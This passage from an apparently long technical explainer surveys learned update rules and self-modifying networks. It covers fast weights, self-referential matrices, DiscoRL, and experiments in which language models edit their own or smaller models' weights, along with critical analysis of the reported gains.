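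A repair becomes permanent only if it fixes the tasks that went wrong and does not lower performance on held-out tasks. SEAL had no such protection in its test with eight passages. With the detailed record of goals and results, the system identified the responsible part of the memory 64.8% of the time, compared with 13.0% when it had only a record of whether the task had succeeded.

The gains are large even for recent frontier models. On simulated retail customer service, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 58.3% to 76.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 72.4% to 87.9%. Task success improved in 35 of the 37 completed combinations of model and benchmark. These figures include the benefit of both the goal list during a task and learning between tasks, so they overstate what the accumulated experience contributes by itself.

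Yu and colleagues describe their loop as bounded because the model, the repairing agent and the acceptance test all stay fixed. The approach suits knowledge that fits in a note, such as which conditions to check before issuing a refund. Giving the model a skill that it can't carry out from written instructions still requires changing the weights.

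## Networks that learn their own update rule

People wrote the update rule for every system described so far, even SEAL, which chose only its training text or settings. A network can also learn to produce weight changes itself. A slower process has to train it to produce useful changes, and that process may be as fixed as ordinary training.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

In a design from the early 1990s, gradient descent trains a slow network, whose weights then stay fixed. The slow network rewrites the weights of a second, fast network for each input, which can be thousands of times in one document.

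The fast weights act as a memory. For each input, the slow network produces a key and a value, both lists of numbers, and stores the value under the key. If the input is a story, the key might stand for a character and the value for the room she is in. The slow network also produces a query, and multiplying the fast weights by the query retrieves the values stored under similar keys.

Suppose the fast weights currently recall 0.2 for some key, and the slow network produces a new value of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.5. The difference is 0.8 and half of that is 0.4, so after the update the memory recalls 0.6. If the same key, value and rate came again, it would recall 0.8. This is the delta rule, which goes back to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. In symbols:

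W_new = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here W is the matrix of fast weights, k the key, v the new value and β the learning rate. Wk is the value the memory currently returns for the key, so v − Wk is the error. Multiplying the error by kᵀ (an outer product) spreads the correction over the matrix, with the largest changes where the key's entries are largest. The 0.6 is exact if the key has length 1.

Updates can interfere with each other. If keys have two entries and the fast weights are (0.2, 0.7), the key (1, 0) recalls 0.2 and the key (0, 1) recalls 0.7. The update above changes the weights to (0.6, 0.7), and (0, 1) still recalls 0.7. But the value recalled by the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both, changes from 0.68 to 0.92. With keys of 64 entries, at most 64 keys can avoid overlapping with each other, so a long enough text will always cause some interference.

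The delta rule is a step of gradient descent. In the one-weight network of the first section, each step covered 40% of the distance to the right answer, and here it covers 50%. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the value is the target, the key is the input and β is the learning rate. In ordinary training, people supply the data and the step size. Here the slow network produces all three separately for each input, although people still chose the formula.

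Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, is mathematically equivalent to the fast-weight systems of the 1990s. Its update adds the new value to the old one, so in the example the memory would go from 0.2 to 1.2, and a repeat would take it to 2.2. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that the slow network in such a model ignores what the fast weights already contain, whereas the delta rule takes it into account. According to *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022), purely additive rules often have trouble connecting distant parts of a sequence, but the delta rule does not.

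Several more recent designs for processing text, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, also amount to fast weights with a particular update rule. These models change a weight matrix as they process a sequence, but the matrix usually starts at zero for each new sequence, so the changes last no longer than activations do. Changes to the slower memory blocks in Nested Learning last longer.

### A matrix that rewrites itself

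The slow network in this design never changes after training, so the system can't revise how it writes to its memory. Researchers have added a third network that programs the slow one, but then the third network is fixed, and if they added a fourth, that one would be fixed instead.

Schmidhuber's proposal from 1993 was to use a single network for every level. It had special outputs that could pick out any of its own weights by number, read it and change it. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived the idea with the delta rule, which changes a whole matrix in one step. For each input x, the matrix W goes through four computations:

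1. Wx gives four things at once: the output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β.
2. Wk gives the old value, v_old.
3. Wq gives the new value, v_new.
4. W becomes W + σ(β)(v_new − v_old)kᵀ, where σ squeezes the learning rate into the range from 0 to 1.

(The inputs, keys and queries also pass through a function that keeps their entries positive and makes them add up to one, which prevents the updates from becoming unstable.)

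The update moves the matrix's response to the key toward its response to the query. The old and new values are as long as the full output of the first computation, so they include the parts that produce future keys, queries and learning rates. Suppose the learning-rate part is 0 for the key and 2 for the query, and the current rate is 0.5. The update moves the response to the key from 0 to 1. Since σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is about 0.73, the next input that resembles this key will cause a larger change than it would have before. In the version that Irie and colleagues tested, the matrix produced four learning rates, one for each part of itself.

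Gradient descent trains only the starting values of W. After that, W can change all of its own values, but the four computations stay the same.

Irie and colleagues first tested the self-referential matrix on few-shot learning. In each trial, the network saw one or five labelled images from each of five classes and then had to classify a new image. They compared it with a delta-rule network, which has separate slow and fast weights. With one example per class, both networks classified 47.0% of photographs correctly (guessing would give 20%). With five examples, the matrix reached 61.4% and the delta-rule network 62.7%, so being able to rewrite its own way of learning gave the matrix no advantage on this test. A network designed specifically for few-shot learning reached 67.1% with five examples.

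The self-referential matrix did better than the delta-rule network when the task changed partway. The researchers showed both networks a stream of handwritten characters that switched to photographs after 74 images, with each label arriving one step late. Both networks classified about 92% of the characters correctly, but the self-referential matrix got 53.3% of the photographs right, compared with 50.4% for the delta-rule network. Both had been trained on such switches, so the experiment doesn't show how either would handle a kind of change that wasn't in its training.

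The other test used six video games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. Each network trained on all six games together for 300 million steps, then played 600 unseen levels of each game. One comparison network was the same matrix with its self-modification switched off, and it had nearly as many trainable weights (959,000 against 968,000). The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

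| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential matrix, self-modification off | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Delta rule, separate slow and fast weights | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Switching self-modification on raised the score on new levels from 15.3 to 20.0. A network that changes its own weights also gains a memory, but memory alone probably doesn't explain the higher score, because these games need little of it and the LSTM did no better than the network without memory. The improvement also depended on the changes building up over time. When the researchers cleared them every 50 steps, the score dropped to 16.1.

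The benefit seems to come from adapting to whichever game is being played. On Bigfish, the version without self-modification scored 15.8 on new levels after training on that game alone, but only 4.7 after training on all six games. The self-modifying version scored 9.0 after training on all six.

The case for self-reference in particular is weaker. The delta-rule network also changes its weights as it plays but can't change how it does so, and it scored within 1.4 points of the self-referential matrix. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.9 across runs and sets of levels. The matrix also varied its learning rates little in the game experiments, where they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 out of a possible range of 0 to 1.

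The matrix also returned to its starting values at the beginning of every episode, so each improvement lasted one game at most. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the changes would keep serving the matrix's training objective if they accumulated over a long run.

### Evolved plasticity

Gradient descent has difficulty training a learner that changes slowly, because it has to trace the effect of each starting value through every later update. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Thomas Miconi used simulated evolution instead, because he judged his networks' lifetimes of 20,000 time steps too long for gradient descent.

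The networks had 70 neurons and learned very simple tasks. In each trial, a network received two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and then had to answer 0 or 1. There are 16 possible rules for turning two such signals into an answer. Miconi held out the rule "answer 1 if the signals match", along with its opposite, and evolved the networks on the other 14. Learning took place in three nested loops:

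- Within a trial, which lasted one simulated second, the network had to keep the first signal in its activations until the second arrived.
- Within a lifetime of 400 trials, the network had to work out the rule from feedback and store it in its connections.
- Across 1,000 generations, evolution adjusted the innate strength of each connection and its plasticity, meaning how much experience could change it.

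The middle loop depends on occasional random nudges that move a neuron's activity up or down. Each connection keeps a fading record of which nudges coincided with which inputs. When the feedback arrives, the connection changes in the direction opposite to the recorded nudge, in proportion to the error. If an upward nudge precedes an error of 0.8 and a downward nudge precedes an error of 0.2, the connection moves down by 0.8 units and up by 0.2. The net change is 0.6 units down, in the direction of the nudge that preceded the smaller error.

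This rule was not enough by itself. At generation 0, with random innate strengths and equal plasticity everywhere, the networks learned little in a lifetime. After 1,000 generations, they could learn the held-out rule in a lifetime. Evolution had never scored any network on that rule, so it can't have built the answer into the innate connections. That can happen in the Baldwin effect, where selection gradually makes learned behaviour inborn. With plasticity switched off, evolution failed even on the 14 training rules, so fixed connections and changing activations were not enough to learn them in a network this small.

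Miconi describes the tasks as closer to learning to memorise than to learning to learn. Each network learned only one rule in its lifetime, so the experiment did not test forgetting. Evolution set how strongly the update rule applied to each connection, but the update rule's formula came from neuroscience and never changed.

The outer loop also relied on an estimated gradient, which made it less like natural evolution than it sounds. In every generation, a program made 500 randomly mutated copies of one network, measured how well each had learned by the end of its life, and averaged the mutations, weighted by the results. This average estimates the gradient, which the program passed to Adam, a standard refinement of gradient descent.

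### DiscoRL: a rule learned from many agents

In the designs so far, people wrote the formula for the weight change and the network learned what to feed into it. DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project, replaced more of the formula. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page that accompanies the team's paper in *Nature*, describes how they learned a rule for reinforcement learning from the experience of a large population of agents.

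A reinforcement learning rule specifies how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. DQN, a well-known rule, trains a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. After each action, DQN moves its estimate for that action towards a target designed by people, which is the reward plus the slightly discounted value of the next situation. If the reward is 1 and the agent values the next situation at 5, the target is slightly less than 1 + 5 = 6.

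In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, produces the targets. It receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs what the agent's action probabilities and predictions should have been. Gradient descent then moves the agent towards those targets. Some of the predictions are lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance, and the meta-network's targets determine what they come to represent.

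The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. The one-weight network, where w was 1, the input 2 and the right answer 6, shows how gradient descent can improve a rule. After one training step with step size s, the weight is 1 + 16s and the squared error is (32s − 4)². At s = 0.05 the squared error is 5.76, and its gradient with respect to s is −153.6, so a larger step size would have left a smaller error. An outer step subtracts 0.0001 times this gradient from s, which raises s to about 0.065. One training step from w = 1 now leaves a squared error of about 3.64. Further outer steps would bring s to 0.125, which solves the example in a single training step.

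DiscoRL uses the same principle with a whole network in place of s. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network. The system measures how well the agents perform after their updates, traces the effect back through those updates to the meta-network, and adjusts its weights so that future agents will do better. Researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

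Oh and colleagues learned one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged on ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional environments. For a later rule, Disco103, they added those environments to the training set. They tested both rules on three games that were in neither training set (Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban). They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, improved with more numerous and varied training environments, and worked for agents much larger than those used to find them. The unassigned predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

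An earlier rule from some of the same researchers had transferred from toy problems to Atari. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called its Atari performance non-trivial, a more modest claim than the one for DiscoRL.

Tests by other researchers complicate the picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the frozen Disco103 rule to train small agents on six games and compared it with DQN. Each agent had 4 million steps. These are the average final scores of five agents per game:

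| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN was ahead on four of the six, although it is a much older rule. The conditions were very different from those of the original work, where agents learned from images and trained for 20 to 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents read the game's memory directly and were still improving on some games when training stopped. So the result doesn't contradict the published benchmarks, but it suggests that the learned rule's advantage depends on agent size and training length.

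Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the learned update rule Disco103. Its weights are frozen, but its internal state carries information from one update of an agent to the next, so the rule can behave differently late in an agent's training. Luo multiplied all the rewards in a simple ball-catching game by a constant. With the internal state working normally, agents learned well for constants from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the state to zero after every update, they learned well only for constants from 1 to 1,000. The rule apparently uses information from earlier updates to adjust to very small rewards. But the resets made no such difference in Breakout.

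Luo also found that agents using Disco103 recovered better than agents using DQN when the controls of the catching game were suddenly reversed. But DQN had a larger store of past experience to train on, so it kept learning from games played with the old controls. When the stores were the same size, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103.

### The outermost loop

Each of these systems learns part of its update rule but still depends on a procedure that it cannot change.

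| System | What changes during use | What the outer procedure sets | Outer procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-rule network | Fast weights | Slow weights | Gradient descent |
| Self-referential matrix | The whole matrix | Its starting values | Gradient descent |
| Miconi's networks | The plastic part of each connection | Innate strengths and plasticity | Simulated evolution |
| DiscoRL | The agent's weights and the rule's internal state | The meta-network's weights | Gradient descent |

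Even the tiny example with the step size s needed an outer step size of 0.0001, which somebody had to choose. A third loop could learn that number too, but it would need its own step size. People also choose which kind of outer procedure to use. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several and recommends, among other things, using a language model to propose new algorithms.

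A fixed outer procedure doesn't have to be more capable than what it produces. DiscoRL's outer loop was ordinary gradient descent, and it found a rule that outperformed several designed by experts. DiscoRL also weakens Byrnes's argument that an outer search can do little more than tune settings when each trial takes months. Oh and colleagues ran their search on games, in which an agent's lifetime is short, and the resulting rule worked for larger agents. The search for Disco103 still took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, according to Gaspard, and a similar search over rules for training large language models would need far more compute per trial.

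People also supplied the 103 games. Gaspard's main experiment was an attempt to automate this by using small random neural networks with random rewards as games. A rule trained on 16 of them outperformed its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, including the six in the table above, but it scored below DQN on all six. A person had still designed the generator and the test used to select the random games.

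Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to remove the outer optimiser. They first show that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing a copy of that network's weights in its memory and updating the copy. If gradient descent finds the starting values in both cases, each kind of network can do whatever the other can, though one may be easier to train. In principle, this supports Byrnes's critic, who thought that stored activations could serve the purpose of new weights. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the proof assumes a large enough memory and doesn't show that training would find such an imitation.

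The difference matters when there is no outer optimiser. Any weight that the network couldn't change would then keep its random starting value for good, so the network has to be able to change all of them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's procedure works like this:

1. Start a pool with one self-referential network that has random weights.
2. Pick a network from the pool, with a strong preference for those that have earned more reward.
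3. Run it on the task for 1,000 steps, while it rewrites its own weights.
4. Add the rewritten network to the pool and go back to step 2.

Copies of the same network diverge because randomness in their actions and in the task leads them to rewrite themselves differently. No program computes gradients or adds mutations to the weights.

The first task was a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward. After about 40 rounds, the procedure found a network that always chose the rewarding lever. When the levers swapped roles at random times, networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch. On Cartpole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the procedure found networks that kept the pole up for about 100 steps.

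Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested whether the self-modifications were useful by comparing the procedure with hill climbing, which uses random noise instead and keeps the best result. Hill climbing did as well on the levers but improved more slowly on Cartpole. They take this as a sign that selection had favoured networks that were good at improving themselves as well as networks that were good at the task.

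That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. The delta-style update makes structured changes to a matrix, and from the first round these could suit Cartpole better than noise, even if the networks never get better at modifying themselves. A better test would give an early and a late network the same skill at balancing the pole, then measure which improves faster.

Even if the late network won, the procedure would have removed only part of the outer loop. In the notation from the first section, the updater U is now inside the network, but the evaluator J is still outside it. People chose the reward, the preference for high scorers, the size of the pool, the architecture and the form of the update. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their procedure counts as a minimal meta-optimiser. It probably does, since it raises scores by repeated selection, as evolution does, and differs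 mainly in where the mutations come from. They point out that selection needs no gradients, so a network could in principle also change its architecture by adding or removing neurons, though it still would not control which networks are run again.

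## Language models that edit their own weights directly

The self-modifying networks of the previous section rewrite their weights by applying a fixed formula to every input. In November 2026, several groups of researchers tried a method closer to programming. They gave a language model the weights of a network as plain numbers, let it write code to examine and change them, and blocked every tool that computes gradients. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT, whose blog post started this work, call the method weight-space programming. Unlike in SEAL, the language model works out the change to each weight itself or writes the code that does.

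### Weakening one direction in a matrix

Several of the edits in these experiments have the same form, and it takes only a few lines to derive. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx. Suppose that when a model is stuck repeating itself, one layer's outputs point unusually far along some direction u, a list of numbers with length 1. The amount of u in an output is the single number uᵀy, so the part of the output that lies along u is u(uᵀy). To weaken that part by a fraction α, we subtract α times it:

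y_new = y − αu(uᵀy) = Wx − αuuᵀWx = (W − αuuᵀW)x

The expression in the last bracket is itself a matrix, so we can build the subtraction into the weights once and then run the network as usual:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

Take W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], u = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Then uuᵀ is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and uuᵀW is [[2, 1], [0, 0]], which keeps the first row of W and sets the second to zero. Subtracting half of that from W leaves [[1, 0.5], [0, 3]]. The input (1, 1) used to produce (3, 3) and now produces (1.5, 3), so the part of the output along u has halved and the rest is unchanged. With α = 1 the part along u would disappear, and with a larger α it would change sign.

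With only one direction, this is the smallest kind of low-rank edit, but it can still change many weights. With u = (0.6, 0.8), the same formula changes all four numbers in W, giving [[1.64, 0.1], [−0.48, 1.8]].

The editor can find u by comparing the layer's average activations on answers that finished with those on answers that didn't. If the averages are (1, 2) and (4, 2), the difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives u = (1, 0). This shows only that the direction is correlated with unfinished answers. The editor has to change the weights and run the network again to find out whether it causes them.

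### GPT-6 Astra repairs a smaller model

Takehi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. Qwen tends to repeat the same reasoning until it reaches its token limit. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, Astra examined the weights in Python and read Qwen's answers to practice math problems. It traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19, then corrected that direction in 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

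| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers cut off at 32,768 tokens (MATH-500) | 93% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

Astra achieved these large gains by getting the small model to finish its answers, without teaching it any mathematics. An answer that never ends usually scores nothing, however good its reasoning, and the original score of 7.9% was close to the share of answers that ended. Because nearly every answer had the same fault, one correction could fix a large share of them. Takehi and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that Astra could remove.

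The blog post also reported experiments on much smaller networks. In one, described in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a simulated car kept driving into a ramp and stalling. In a single reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the 171,664 weights that controlled the car, which then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In another, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout, without running any code. That network scored 517, while one of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

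Reading weights without tools seems to work only for tiny networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Liu and Yang found Astra reliable on networks of 353 weights but worse at 3,457. It also cites Lehmann's observation that Astra repaired game-playing networks by rebuilding their behaviour, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. So a successful repair doesn't always mean the editor found the fault. For the language model, Astra had to rely on code and experiments. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) applies the procedure to Qwen models of 0.8 and 9 billion weights. The editor gets a Python environment and 50 requests to run the model, but it can't change the token table or the output layer.

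Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested the published edit independently and measured 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500. Their results confirm that the edited weights work, but don't show that Astra would find them again.

Gradient descent can fix the same fault far faster. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used it to find an edit in nine minutes on one graphics processor, from 7,111 of the small model's own answers. That edit changes 4,096 weights in the first three layers (140 in the smallest version) and adds nearly the same numbers to the activations whatever the input. In the paper's tests, Astra's edit rarely ended the loops when the limit was about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of 32,768, so the large gains in the table depend partly on the higher limit.

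The advantage of having a language model write the change may be that people can read it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had frontier models edit weaker ones for particular tasks. The runs that finished matched fine-tuning, sometimes by changing only a few thousand weights, and the paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy". The editing models also used what they already knew about the task. When they had to work from sixteen examples alone, only the strongest one stayed close to fine-tuning. An outside editor can therefore put some of its own knowledge into the weaker model, which a model that edits itself cannot do.

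### A model as its own editor

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the stronger model. They used four open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, and gave each one a session on its own weights:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics and receives the graded answers.
2. On each turn, it takes one action. It can run Python code on its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its own activations on texts it chooses.
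3. It has 200 code runs and 20 requests to run itself, within a limit of a few hours. The software refuses gradients, optimisers, and edits that only multiply a whole matrix by one number.
4. At the end, it submits its edit or withdraws it.

The edits change only the copy that answers the practice problems. The copy that reasons and makes the edits keeps its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit can't damage it.

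The model's instructions described the method, which was to look at its wrong and unfinished answers first, find the components responsible, try several edit strengths, and keep an edit only if it helped on other problems. They also included a function that computes W − αuuᵀW. The model still had to choose which answers to compare, which layers to change and how strongly to change them.

The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" to change. The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 comparisons in which its unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and its edited version solved none. It kept adding edits, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-weight model mostly added random noise to its last layers, tested the result only on problems it already failed, and submitted an edit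 that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In its first session, the largest model tested an edit, found no benefit on a broad set of problems and withdrew it. The researchers then gave it a second session with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 16,384, which made each test much faster. The model found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while nearly all the finished ones were correct. It first tried removing the direction that separated the two groups in layers 56 and 48, but this made results worse. It then took the average difference between 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at layer 8 and weakened that direction by 5% (α = 0.05). Results were better with this edit in all three of its tests.

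Fan and colleagues tested the edit with the longer limit on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A gain of that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the edit did nothing.

The paper describes self-editing as an ability that emerges with scale, but only the largest model had a second session with faster tests. In the first session, which all four sizes had, no model improved itself, and the largest model's advantage was that it identified a useless edit and withdrew it. One session per size is also very little evidence for a trend.

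### Eight sessions with an outside check

In a second set of sessions, the largest model could compare up to four edits at once, and an outside check came before the final decision. The software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the session couldn't see. The model received the result and then chose whether to submit. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions. Three ended with no edit, the model withdrew its edit after the check in two more, and it submitted the following three:

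| Session | The edit | Gain on the hidden practice problems | Accuracy on the 490 held-out problems | 95% interval for the held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 3.0 to the "time-step bias" of 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | Reverses one direction in layer 63 (α = 5) | 6.6 points | 61.3% | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 8 | Adds 0.5 to the time-step bias of 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% | 5.0 to 8.1 |

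The unedited model scored 57.2%, so the best edit gained 6.6 points, which is too much to attribute to picking the luckiest of a few attempts. This edit raises the time-step bias instead of using the formula for weakening a direction. Three quarters of the model's layers use a form of linear attention, the fast-weight memory described in the previous section, and this memory fades as the text goes on. According to the explanation the model generated, raising the bias makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck. A small change in the rate of fading can have a large effect over many tokens. A memory that keeps 99% of its contents at each token has 37% left after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 98% has 13% left.

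The paper says that the model "keeps getting better" over the eight sessions, but the gains don't build on each other, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 61.3% to 63.8% because the three attempts happened to come in that order, which had a one-in-six chance. If session 8 had come first, the later edits would have lowered the accuracy of the model in use. The outside check would not have prevented this, since it compared each edit with the original model rather than with the best edit so far. Ranking the edits by their results on the hidden practice problems would also have picked session 2's edit over session 8's.

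As of 26 November, the Rio Times' automated newsroom had found no independent replication of the recent preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

### Where the gain comes from

Any answer still unfinished at 16,384 tokens counted as wrong, so we can separate two possible sources of the improvement. The model might finish more answers, or a larger share of the finished answers might be right. Dividing accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives the last column:

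| Model | Answers finished | Answers correct | Correct among those finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Session 2's edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8's edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edits helped the model finish more answers, but the accuracy of finished answers stayed at 86%. Its reasoning may have improved slightly if the newly finished answers were to harder problems, but most of the gain clearly came from finishing more often.

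Literal repetition was a smaller part of the problem than it was for Astra's patient. The original 27-billion-weight model ran out of tokens in 33.6% of its answers but ended in a loop in only 5.6%. Most of the other answers that ran out of tokens were too long. A higher limit also helps with long answers, but each one then takes more computing. On the 256 practice problems at the start of a session, the same model solved 18.8% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 61.7% with a limit of 16,384, a far bigger difference than any edit made. A good edit provides some of that benefit without extra computing per answer.

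This method is well suited to fixing long and looping answers because the failure is common, easy to see, measurable after a few dozen answers, and probably due to a small number of settings. Missing knowledge has none of these advantages. If a model has never learned a theorem, comparing its activations on right and wrong answers won't supply it, and the model has no outside source to copy it from.

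### Repairing a damaged copy

A model that fails to improve itself may be bad at editing weights, or its weights may contain no fault that a small edit can fix. To tell these apart, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of each model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the matrix's usual weights. The copy then solved no problems. The undamaged model had to repair it, knowing only that some values were corrupt.

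The 27-billion-weight model first looked for the damage in the early layers and made several edits that didn't help. Then it divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30, where the damaged matrix was, and at most 162.3 in the other matrices it checked. The model reduced every weight larger than 15 times the median to that size, in the damaged matrix and in 19 undamaged ones.

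The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 held-out problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. When the researchers kept only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also changing undamaged matrices. On six sets of questions about images, a type of problem not used in the session, the repair raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original model.

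The model didn't recover the lost weights, and the new values in the eight rows don't resemble the old ones. Shrinking huge random numbers to small random numbers was enough because the rest of the network could work without those rows. The fault was also easy to spot, because only the most extreme damage was usable as a test. When the researchers tried noise of 20 and 60 times the usual spread, the copy worked about as well as the original. Even so, the smaller models failed to find the fault. The 9-billion-weight model wrote code that printed the spread of every matrix, and the damaged one had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model didn't mention it.

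### SELFWRITE: edits that build on each other

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the edited model never edited itself again. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, took that step with a system called SELFWRITE. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, another open model of 27 billion weights, and ran five generations. In each generation:

1. The current model answers 500 new mathematics problems, four times each.
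2. Eight separate sessions of the model study these answers, its activations and its weights. Each session has up to 30 rounds of tool use and ends with a program that builds one low-rank edit.
3. The software tests each edit once on a fixed set of 500 problems, the gate, which the editor never sees.
4. The edit with the largest gain becomes part of the weights, and the edited model starts the next generation. If no edit gains anything, the model stays as it is.

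An edit can use at most 64 directions in any matrix, and its overall size can't exceed a tenth of the matrix's. As in the previous experiment, people suggested a technique. The prompt describes how to compare a layer's activations on right and wrong answers and remove the direction that separates them.

| Generation | Gain on the gate | Accuracy on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 73.95% |
| 1 | 1.20 points | 75.15% |
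| 2 | 0.50 | 75.65% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 75.75% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 76.45% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 76.45% |

Four edits accumulated in one set of weights, and the models that wrote the last three had already edited themselves. This is the clearest example in these experiments of a changed system making the next change. The gains are small, though: the gate consists of 2,000 answers, and the third edit improved the total by only two. Picking the best of eight edits on the same problems also favours lucky ones, which can inflate the gate figures.

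Zhang and Li therefore kept another 500 problems out of the loop. On these, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, or 11 more problems. Their results table gives no confidence interval for either gain. As a rough guide, the intervals in Fan and colleagues' test, which used nearly as many problems and twice as many answers to each, extended about 1.4 to 1.7 points either side of the estimate. An interval that wide around SELFWRITE's 1.45-point gain would extend down to about zero, so the improvement may be real but is close to what chance could produce.

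The gains don't show that the model became a better editor, either. They were smaller after the first generation, and there were none in the fifth, though the easy improvements may have run out. A comparison with the unrevised updater is again missing. Here, that would mean having the original model write edits for a later generation.

### Self-WSP and random edits

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, made that kind of comparison with a much smaller model, the same Qwen3.5-0.8B that Astra repaired. This model can't reliably write code, so they gave it a form to fill in. The model sees a list of 318 tensors (the named matrices and vectors that hold its weights), picks one or two, and receives some of their values and statistics. It then selects a block of weights and one of seven operations, such as multiplying the block by a number or setting it to zero.

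A fixed program tests each edit on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit only if the total number of correct answers rises enough and the model does no worse on either batch. The edited model then both answers the questions and proposes the next edit.

The form had two versions. The shuffled version listed the tensors in random order, used 32 questions per batch and accepted a gain of one answer. The ordered version listed them by layer, and the model had to choose a layer first. It used 128 questions per batch and required a gain of at least three answers. Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that chose tensors and operations at random, under the rules of the shuffled version. The table gives some of the best test scores.

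| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Best of 352 single random edits | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Random search, shuffled version | 32.8% | No improvement |
| Self-editing, shuffled version | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Self-editing, ordered version | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| Shuffled version, then ordered version | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| Astra's main edit | 66.9% | 49.5% |

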